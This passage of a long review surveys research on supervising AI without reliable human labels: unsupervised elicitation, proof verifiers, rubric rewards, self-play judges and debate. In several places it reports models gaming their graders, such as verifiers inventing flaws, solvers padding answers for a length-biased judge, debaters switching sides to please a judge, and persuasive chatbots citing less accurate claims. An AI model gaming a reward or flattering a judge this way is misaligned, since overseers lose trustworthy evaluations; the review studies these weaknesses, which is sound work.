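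The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of incompatible claims. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The second pair compares cheating on a programming test with writing correct code in the same way. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless makes each label easy to predict from the others. Labeling lying and cheating as more harmless would also be consistent, but it fits the model's existing concept of harmlessness less well, so it scores lower.

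There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the finished labels:

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
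|---|---|---|
| Checking grade-school mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better chat reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) |

On chat, the gold label was the majority view of four people, so the model's own labels were a better guide to that majority than labels from single annotators.

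The method's labels also worked better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors. In weak-to-strong training, by contrast, random errors usually do less damage. Wen and colleagues suspect that their labels worked better because they matched the model's own understanding of the task, which is an advantage only if that understanding is right.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with a preference they chose to be arbitrary. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem.

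They also trained a chat assistant from Claude Sonnet 4, using a reward model built from 5,000 comparisons that the pretrained model had labeled. A production reward model at Anthropic rated the assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels. The assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better on mathematics and code, which would make human supervision easier to match on chat.

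### How much the benchmarks prove

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) got similar results with much simpler methods. On the chat comparisons, showing the model a single example with a random label brought it within one percentage point of a model shown correctly labeled examples. On mathematics, training a model on its own first guesses, after removing contradictions, almost matched training on correct labels. They conclude that closing most of the gap on such datasets is "not a very high bar".

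Correct labels helped more with more data. With more than ten times as much, they raised accuracy by about 10 points, while most of the simple methods did not improve and some fell to near chance.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method. On chat, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions test used the answer key to determine which pairs of answers to a question were both true or both false. One obviously false answer could then reveal the labels of the others, so the 90.9% may be too high.

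Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that when methods train without labels, the supervision comes from the pretrained model's expectations about which answers go together. Their theory predicts that such methods succeed when those expectations are close to the truth. If people hold a false belief consistently and write about it often, the method could settle on that belief.

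### A feature more prominent than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests were unrealistically easy. In those tests, truth was usually the most prominent difference between answers, the training data contained similar numbers of right and wrong answers, and every question had an answer. The researchers built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested a range of methods on them, using Llama 3.1 models that answered without reasoning first.

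In bootstrapping, a model labels some examples, has those labels added to its next prompt, and repeats the process. Most of the other methods train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on correctly labeled claims about which of two numbers is larger. Label-free probes searched for a consistent difference between the model's internal activity when a claim was followed by "true" and when the same claim was followed by "false".

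For the first challenge, the researchers paired a right and a wrong solution to each grade-school mathematics problem and added a distraction to one of them at random. Saying that a professor agreed with one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. The methods seemed to pick up whichever feature was most salient to the model.

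The methods failed more seriously on political statements. Canavan and colleagues used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly every method's predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy, and the only exceptions combined many probes. On online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about the latter.

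### Unbalanced training data

A developer without labels cannot make sure that a dataset contains as many wrong answers as right ones. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct mathematics solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. Surprisingly, two label-free probes did at least as well when trained on only wrong solutions as on a balanced set, but they did much worse when trained on only right ones. The drop with only right solutions is more worrying because most of a capable model's work may be correct.

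A more realistic version of the test used sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences were safe, while others ended by running a harmless stand-in for malware. Each method's score was how often it rated a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe was trained only on number comparisons, so this imbalance did not affect its training data. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

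### Mathematics mixed with politics

For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues combined solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with liberal and conservative claims about policy. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the political claims so that none could be objectively right or wrong. For example, one answer to a question about how the law should treat the right to bear arms was that the right is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give high scores to right solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to political claims.

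The researchers checked how well each method separated right solutions from wrong ones, and also measured its relative confidence on mathematics:

relative confidence = ½V(M) / [½V(M) + ½V(P) + ¼(difference between the mean scores)²]

Here V(M) is the variance of the scores on mathematics, meaning how widely they are spread, and V(P) is the variance on politics. The following invented scores show why both measures are necessary:

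| Behavior | Right solution | Wrong solution | Liberal claim | Conservative claim | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain about politics | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Treats liberal claims as correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Mostly separates mathematics from politics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 3% |

All three methods would rank the mathematics solutions perfectly, so a test on mathematics alone could not tell them apart.

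In the experiment, some methods scored above 0.8 at separating right solutions from wrong ones, but every method without labels for the mixed data, including the easy-to-hard probe, had a relative confidence below 60%. In a March 2026 blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues report that some label-free methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping classified all the liberal answers as correct.

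Bootstrapping may fail this way because it feeds a model's guesses back to it as true-or-false examples. A slight initial preference for liberal answers would make the examples lean liberal, and the next round of answers would lean further. The labels end up consistent, and nothing in the process favors leaving a question open.

A probe trained on the mixed data did much better when the researchers gave it correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for every political claim, so the model's internal activity contained enough information to distinguish the two kinds of question. But someone had to decide which questions had no determinate answer, and people may dispute that judgment.

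Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and adding label-free training to easy labels. Both sometimes helped, but no technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges. They acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic, and that the sharp contrast between the subjects caused some of the failures. They did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and they used bootstrapping, which takes less compute, in place of internal coherence maximization. Even so, they warn that relying on grade-school mathematics or standard preference data "would likely produce overoptimistic results" if real tasks pose similar challenges.

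### Why hard value questions may be different in kind

A hard mathematics problem usually takes more steps, or less obvious steps, than an easy one, but the same rules determine whether each step is correct. Value questions are often easy because every consideration favors the same option, or hard because the considerations conflict.

Suppose a model chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of honesty and kindness. In the easy cases, one action is both more honest and kinder, so any positive weights give the right answer. A white lie is kinder but less honest than the truth, so the choice depends on the relative weights. More easy cases would not determine the relative weights, so the model would have to get them from somewhere else, perhaps from the most common view in its pretraining data.

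Models can struggle when the form of a task changes, even if the task has a clear answer. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most training methods improved performance on larger problems of the same form, but that training on one representation of a procedure gave almost no benefit, or even hurt performance, when the same procedure appeared in a different representation.

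Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers could not directly measure how a model generalizes on tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, so they would have to predict it. If a model trained on grade-school math problems can solve olympiad problems, that is weak evidence of how it will generalize to a harder task that requires a new judgment about what matters.

Label-free methods work on some questions about values when the task is to predict what a particular group thinks. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used internal coherence maximization to label survey questions as people from a given country or political group would answer them. With these labels as examples, a model predicted the most common answer in a country 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from real survey data. For American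 political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. The examples clearly helped with Democrats and Republicans but not with political independents, whose views may be harder to infer from one another. These predictions can be checked against what people said in the surveys, but the surveys don't show which group is right.

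## Learned verifiers from mathematics to writing

Label-free methods rely on what a model already represents as true, whereas learned verifiers are trained on labels that people trust. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier to give each solution to a grade-school mathematics problem a single score, using only labels for whether the solution reached the right answer. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had people label the individual steps of solutions and trained a verifier to score each step.

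Developers usually take the lowest step score as the score of the solution, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. They can then generate many solutions and keep the one with the highest score, or take a vote on the answer in which each solution is weighted by its score. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, while two give 15 and score 0.9 and 0.8. A majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15 by 1.7 to 0.7.

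### Proofs that a model checks itself

Many proofs have no final answer to check against a reference. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The verifier reads a proof without a reference solution, lists its problems, and grades it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Mathematicians graded the first training proofs, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its grades were to theirs.

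A verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. The researchers trained a meta-verifier to assess whether the listed problems exist and justify the grade. After they added its assessments to the reward, the average quality score of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades remained equally accurate. But the meta-verifier also supplied those quality scores, so the verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier scores highly, whether or not they are accurate.

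The model that writes the proofs also has to grade them. Without special training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward, for responses in the required format, was

reward = 0.76 × proof's grade + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-assigned grade × quality of its self-critique

If its proof is fatally flawed, the model gets a reward of up to 0.24 for rating it that way and no reward for rating it as perfect. In the last two rounds of training, new labels came from repeated runs of the verifier and meta-verifier instead of from mathematicians.

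Using a lot of computation, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's own grades.

As in debate, the approach works because confirming a flaw in a proof is easier than finding it. A complaint that an essay is unoriginal is much harder to confirm.

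### Step scorers outside mathematics

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested whether step scorers trained on mathematics help in other subjects. They used college-level multiple-choice questions and had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 solutions to each. The table compares an ordinary majority vote with a vote weighted by the stronger of two mathematics scorers:

| Subject | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Gain in points |
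|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 67.2% | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 61.5% | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 60.7% | 2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | 36.3% | 0.4 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 45.2% | 0.3 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 75.7% | 0.3 |

There were at most 150 questions per subject, so the gains in law, philosophy and biology are each worth about half a question.

Zeng and colleagues then produced VersaPRM by training a mathematics scorer further on solutions from 14 subjects. In law, VersaPRM improved on majority voting by 7.9%, while the mathematics scorers improved on it by at most 1.3%. The variety of subjects mattered, since a scorer trained on a random sample of the new data did better than one trained on an equally large sample of mathematics alone, and was slightly better even on mathematics.

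However, VersaPRM's training labels depended on an answer key. A larger Llama model, given the correct answer, looked for the first faulty step in each solution. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of its verdicts that a solution was sound. After they removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from its instructions, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. VersaPRM is therefore good evidence that step scoring can extend to new subjects, but only for questions with known answers, such as multiple-choice questions about law, which are more like mathematics problems than like advising a client.

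Scoring steps may not be the best choice outside mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared four types of verifier. On mathematics, where people had labeled the steps, a classifier that scored steps did better than one that scored whole solutions. Across the 14 subjects that Zeng and colleagues used, the two classifiers did about equally well, and the most reliable verifier was one that wrote out an evaluation of the whole solution before giving a verdict.

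Lee and colleagues blame noisy step labels and long solutions. If a scorer wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a sound solution with 10 steps has an 18% chance of having at least one step rejected, and one with 50 steps has a 64% chance. Step scorers also penalize a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it. A developer who compared the two classifiers only on mathematics would have paid for step labels that helped little in other domains.

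### Writing without mistakes to find

Comparing two texts is harder for reward models when neither contains an obvious mistake. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by language models, including stories, speeches and advertisements. They excluded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request, as well as pairs whose texts differed greatly in length. Trained annotators graded the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark includes the pairs for which at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the grades differed by at least one point.

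Guessing would score 50%:

| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| *Gives a score directly* | | |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| *Reasons in writing first* | | |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

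The standard models, which give a score directly, averaged 52.7%. This figure may contain an error, because the English results for AceMath and the larger Skywork model are identical in seven of eight genres. Leaving out both sets of results raises the average only to 54.7%, so the conclusion does not change.

Only one reward model that reasons first reached the 81.8% accuracy that the paper's abstract reports for such models, and it did so only in English. The three reasoning reward models averaged about 65% over both languages, and one was close to chance in Chinese. Reasoning also made no consistent difference among 14 general-purpose models that judged the pairs without special training. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason first, scored 68.7%. Something other than reasoning must therefore explain much of the best reward model's lead.

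Ying and colleagues also report that accuracy varied widely by genre. On Chinese poetry, for example, it ranged from 18.2% to 81.8%. But judging from the scores, there were only about 11 pairs of Chinese poems, so these results correspond to 2 and 9 correct choices, and much of the variation could be luck.

### Accuracy by domain

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect errors. A broader benchmark supports this. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, asked models to pick the one acceptable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for the smaller Skywork model from the writing test and for its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score:

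| Domain | What is wrong with the bad answers | Earlier model | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | They miss the point of the request | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Safety | They handle a risky request badly | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Factuality | They contain false statements | 69.9% | 84.6% |
| Mathematics | They reach a wrong result | 62.8% | 77.6% |
| Precise instructions | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 42.5% | 66.3% |

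The focus domain includes writing requests. The earlier model almost always picked the on-topic answer out of four, but it did little better than guessing when it had to choose the better of two English texts that both answered the request. This drop may be partly because the pairs were close, since many contained a "creative" text and a "competent" one, and up to a third of the annotators could have disagreed with the label.

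Every domain in the table has right and wrong answers. Malik and colleagues chose this design partly because preference labels are subjective. A high overall score on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can judge style, originality or research ideas.

Reward models do better in some domains than in mathematics. On *RM-Bench* (2024), the earlier Skywork model picked the better answer in only 28.4% of the hardest mathematics pairs, in which the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Guessing would score 50%. By 2026, its successor was getting 85% of the hard pairs right across mathematics, code, chat and safety. The writing results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better on writing as well.

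### Rubric rewards

A rubric splits one large judgment into criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of them that an answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a task is to explain why a company went bankrupt. The rubric gives a weight of 1 to the date, 1 to the size of the debt and 3 to the reason lenders refused to help. An answer with only the date and the size of the debt scores 2/5 = 0.4, and an answer with only the reason scores 3/5 = 0.6. If the three weights were equal, the first answer would score higher, with 0.67 against 0.33.

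Experts can write rubrics by hand, as physicians did for HealthBench, but training needs thousands of rubrics, so developers usually have a language model write them. The model may work from the request alone or from a source such as a research paper or an encyclopedia article.

Scoring each criterion separately can make the reward more useful. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research reports, using as the reward either one overall score from a judge or separate scores for the criteria in a rubric. With a standard training algorithm, the model scored 38.6 with overall scores and 42.8 with criterion scores after one pass through the data. After a second pass, it scored 32.1 and 41.2, so training on overall scores had left it no better than before. With a variant of the algorithm, however, the two rewards worked about equally well. The judge used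 in training also graded the final reports, so higher scores may reflect a closer fit to that judge's scoring rather than better reports.

The researchers also argue that rubric scores become less useful as training proceeds, because once every answer meets the easy or stylistic criteria, those criteria no longer separate good answers from bad ones. They propose having the judge compare answers in repeated tournaments, with the rubric as a guide. The best version scored 55.1, but the same design scored only 46.0 with three repetitions instead of eight, so the results were quite unstable.

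### Self-play on open-ended tasks

In self-play, a model generates its own training tasks. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended this to tasks without a single right answer by giving copies of one model three roles. A challenger uses a Wikipedia article to write a task, such as a summary or a plan. A judge, which stays fixed, uses the same article to write a rubric. A solver does the task without the article, so it has to search for the information, and the judge marks its answer against the rubric. The challenger earns the most reward when the solver meets about half of the criteria, which keeps the tasks difficult as the solver improves.

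Kwan and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Over three rounds, average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks rose by 5.4 to 10.4 points, about the same gain as training on 9,000 prompts collected by others. These benchmarks resembled the training, since a language model graded them and some use rubrics. But the models also gained 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions with known answers, which were not part of the training, so they had evidently become better at finding and using facts.

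The judge tended to give higher marks to longer answers, so the reward included a penalty for length. Without the penalty, one solver's answers grew until the solver cut its reasoning short to make room for them. Its average score fell to 32.8, below the 37.7 it had before training, while the run with the penalty reached 43.1. The two runs looked much alike after two rounds, and the damage appeared only in the third, so a short trial would have missed the problem. To set the penalty, the researchers had to decide how long an answer could be before it lost marks.

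The size of the model that wrote the rubrics affected scores more than the size of the model that marked with them. Changing the marking model's size from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters changed the average score by only 0.7 points, while using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics instead of an 8-billion one lowered it by 2.8 points. The smaller model's rubrics often left out specific facts from the article, and almost any answer on the right topic could meet the vague criteria that remained.

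In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) also used a challenger and a solver, but their judge was a reward model that kept learning during self-play. To avoid training it on its own judgments, they labeled pairs of answers by how the models had produced them. They ranked the solver's answer above the challenger's because only the solver had been trained to answer. They also ranked an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

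These assumptions were not always right. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers, it preferred the solver's in 88% of cases in the first round and about 66% later on. It preferred the assembled answers in 21% of cases in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth, though the figure later reached 70% to 80%. In the early rounds, half of the judge's training pairs came from a rule that Opus's comparisons usually contradicted.

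Updating the judge still seemed to help, especially on open-ended tasks. The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter solver:

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Self-play with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Self-play with an updated judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With the fixed judge, progress stopped after about three rounds, while the full system kept improving through the tenth. Chu and colleagues believe the solver had reached the limit of what the fixed judge could tell apart. The gains may not be general, though, because a Llama model that already had instruction training improved by only 0.3 points on open-ended tasks. The larger gains may partly reflect models without such training learning to behave like assistants.

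Unlike SCOPE, J-Zero did not penalize length. Much of its open-ended improvement came on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that corrects for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the improvement. The updated judge also became better at recognizing good answers written in a plain style. Its accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, which should make it harder for a solver to win through polished style.

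### Whether rubrics make judgment checkable

Supporters of rubrics could reply that judgment-heavy tasks are less of a problem than they seem. A judge that cannot reliably grade an essay can still check small things, such as whether it mentions a date, and enough of these checks might combine into an accurate grade.

SCOPE supports this for part of the work. Its judge could take dates, names and amounts from an article and use them as a partial answer key. The average gain was 11.1 points on research and scholarly questions but only 4.3 on creative writing, where there are fewer facts to check.

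But someone still has to choose the criteria and their weights. In the bankruptcy example, the judge could mark every criterion correctly and still reward the worse answer because the weights were wrong. SCOPE gave all criteria equal weight, which is also a judgment about what matters. People often disagree about the weights on questions of value.

Criteria that are easy to check also can't distinguish between answers that all meet them. In the writing test, both texts in a pair had already passed a screen for errors and for following the request. To rank them, a rubric would need criteria such as originality or emotional force, which require the kind of judgment the rubric was supposed to replace.

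Better marking may not solve this problem. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge's marking was probably sound, but the rubric seems to have left out qualities such as relevance and conciseness. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that scores from reward models and model judges "remain proxies for the intended objective".

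Developers could test a rubric by asking experts who have not seen it to compare answers from before and after training. If the rubric scores rise but the experts do not prefer the new answers, either the marking is wrong or the rubric leaves out something important. Developers could find out which by having the experts also mark a sample of the criteria. This would take far less expert time than grading every training answer but would still depend on the experts' judgment.

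## Persuasion and correctness in debates on contested questions

Debate might help where a rubric cannot, because each side can argue for its own view of what matters and the judge can hear both before deciding. Irving and colleagues named subjective and moral questions as a topic for future research on debate. But it is unclear what would count as success on such questions, because nobody can measure how often a judge is right about whether to tell a white lie or how heavily to tax inheritance.

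### Substitutes for a correct answer

Researchers look for signs that a verdict depends on something other than the merits of the two positions. One way is to have each debater argue both sides. Suppose the "yes" side of a question wins 80% of the time when debater X defends it against Y, and 70% when Y defends it against X. X then wins 80% of debates as "yes" and 30% as "no", an average of 55%, so X is slightly more skilled. The "yes" side wins 75% on average, so the verdict depends much more on the position than on the debater. That could be because "yes" is the better answer or because the judge is biased toward it.

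Researchers can also compare the position a model defends with the one it held beforehand. The case for debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, but a debater that sincerely defends a false statement isn't lying. If models argue more persuasively for what they believe, sincere debaters would have an advantage even where nobody knows the right answer. That advantage would help the judge only if the models' beliefs were worth following.

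Another test is to give the same rhetorical device to one side and then to the other. If the verdict switches to favor whichever side has the device, it depends on more than the merits. Researchers can also check the individual facts in an argument when nobody can check its conclusion.

A judge could avoid being swayed by the debaters' skill or rhetoric by ignoring the debate and always choosing the conventional answer. These tests can therefore identify a bad judge, but passing them doesn't show that a judge is good.

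### Arguing for and against a model's own beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on questions without an answer key. They began with 250 moral scenarios and 50 matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for a clear position on each question five times, and treated the most common response as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's position changed, leaving 145. The researchers acknowledge that this is a relatively weak measure of belief.

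Before some of the debates, a model read a description of a judge whose views clashed with its own belief, then chose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might read that the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favor, but they rarely switched without a description. Expecting an opponent did not reliably reduce switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would contradict them, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

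The models were told to win, so choosing the judge's side was a sensible strategy. But the judge descriptions were fictitious, and the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective, so the experiment does not show whether pleasing a judge wins debates. If pleasing a judge does help, training could push models toward whatever their judges already think.

In the main set of debates, both debaters wrote three turns of about 200 words, each argued both sides, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. Carro and colleagues summarized the results with Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

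probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

The strongest debater, o3, had a rating of 110.7 and the weakest, Gemini, had −88.3. These ratings imply that o3 had a 76% chance of beating Gemini, and it won 80% of their debates. The researchers then gave each model one rating for defending its belief and another for arguing against it. All four models had a higher rating when they defended their belief, and they were also more persuasive on that side in consultancy.

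Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own opinions could explain the result. On average, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. Suppose the judge and all four models share the conventional view on a question, such as that a personal trainer should not invent qualifications. If the judge picks that side 85% of the time regardless of the arguments, every model wins 85% of its debates when it defends its belief and 15% when it argues against it, even if its arguments for both sides are equally good. The questions included many easy cases like this. A better test would hold the position fixed and compare a model that believes it with an equally skilled model that does not.

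The researchers also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of individual arguments from the debates. Each pair contained one argument for a model's belief and one against it, both written by that model on the same question. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may produce more elaborate arguments because it takes more effort, though they are unsure whether this finding about people applies to models. Another possibility is that an unconventional position needs more evidence because readers will not accept it on trust.

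Rewarding debaters for winning would favor arguments for what they believe, while rewarding them for the quality of their arguments would favor arguments against it. This conflict is easier to understand if the verdicts mostly reflected the judge's opinions. Both measures came from model judges, so the experiment cannot show which arguments people would find more persuasive.

### Rhetorical devices in detective debates

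In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested human judges with debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side presented facts from the story, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The judges read only the debate. Although the stories have known solutions, the researchers mainly measured how far a rhetorical device moved verdicts toward the side that used it, which does not require knowing the correct answer.

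Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 altered versions, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered version, one side used one of four devices. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and received a bonus if they identified the culprit.

| Device | What the debater did | Shift toward that side, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added another reason and supporting facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
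| Anchoring | Kept returning to a fact from the opening | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| All four together | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

No single device had a statistically significant effect, but all four estimates were similar and each came from only 72 to 76 people. The study was probably too small to detect the effect of any one device.

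When the first speaker used a device, 66.9% of judges chose that speaker's side, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The difference is 17.2 points, or about one verdict in six, and the combined figure of 8.6 points is half of it.

In the ordinary debates, however, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker's side. The first speaker therefore gained nothing by using a device, while the second speaker gained about 21 points. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this difference may be partly due to chance. It could also mean that a device mainly helps the side that is behind.

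Six models judged every altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the device and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Because of this selection, the 8.6 points overstate the effect of an arbitrary piece of jargon or repetition. But training also selects for whatever sways a judge, over far more attempts, so the selected debates may be closer than unselected ones to what a trained debater would produce.

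Some of the shift may also have been reasonable, since the verbose debaters gave an additional reason with its own evidence, and a judge can be right to find two reasons more convincing than one.

The researchers gave devices to both sides equally often, so overall accuracy stayed at just over half with or without a device. The reported totals imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the culprit's accuser used the device and about 43% when the other side did. Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right in 63% of debates when the culprit's accuser spoke first and in 41% when the accuser spoke second. The model judge in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues had the opposite bias, favoring whoever spoke second when debaters took turns.

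Recognizing the device helped judges resist it but did not make them more accurate. Only 30% of those who saw an altered debate could say which side was using a device. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, yet both groups were right about half the time. The side using the device was right in about half of the debates, so distrusting it led judges away from the truth about as often as toward it. Even the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

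Physical evidence in the story seemed to help judges more. In one story, a guest stole a diamond necklace, and the clue was the marks her heels left in the carpet. Of the 50 judges who explained their verdict, 34 relied on physical evidence, and 29 of them were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those who were wrong focused on another guest's large coat pockets. The pattern did not hold in the story about a missing quarterback, and a dispute about values may offer no physical evidence.

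### Persuasive chatbots and factual accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied persuasion on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

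The 707 issues had no correct answers, but the researchers could check the facts the models cited. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The changes that made models more persuasive generally made their claims less accurate:

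| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Using the newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model trained to predict persuasion | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 |

The figures in the last two rows are for Llama models. In the first row, the persuasion figure is an average across models, and the accuracy figure is for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Its claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

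False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and accuracy fell as that number rose. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is about 16 accurate claims and 7 false ones per conversation, compared with about 5 accurate claims and 1 false one on average.

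In the reading experiments, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Unlike those debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues' models had no opponent, and no software marked which of their evidence was genuine.

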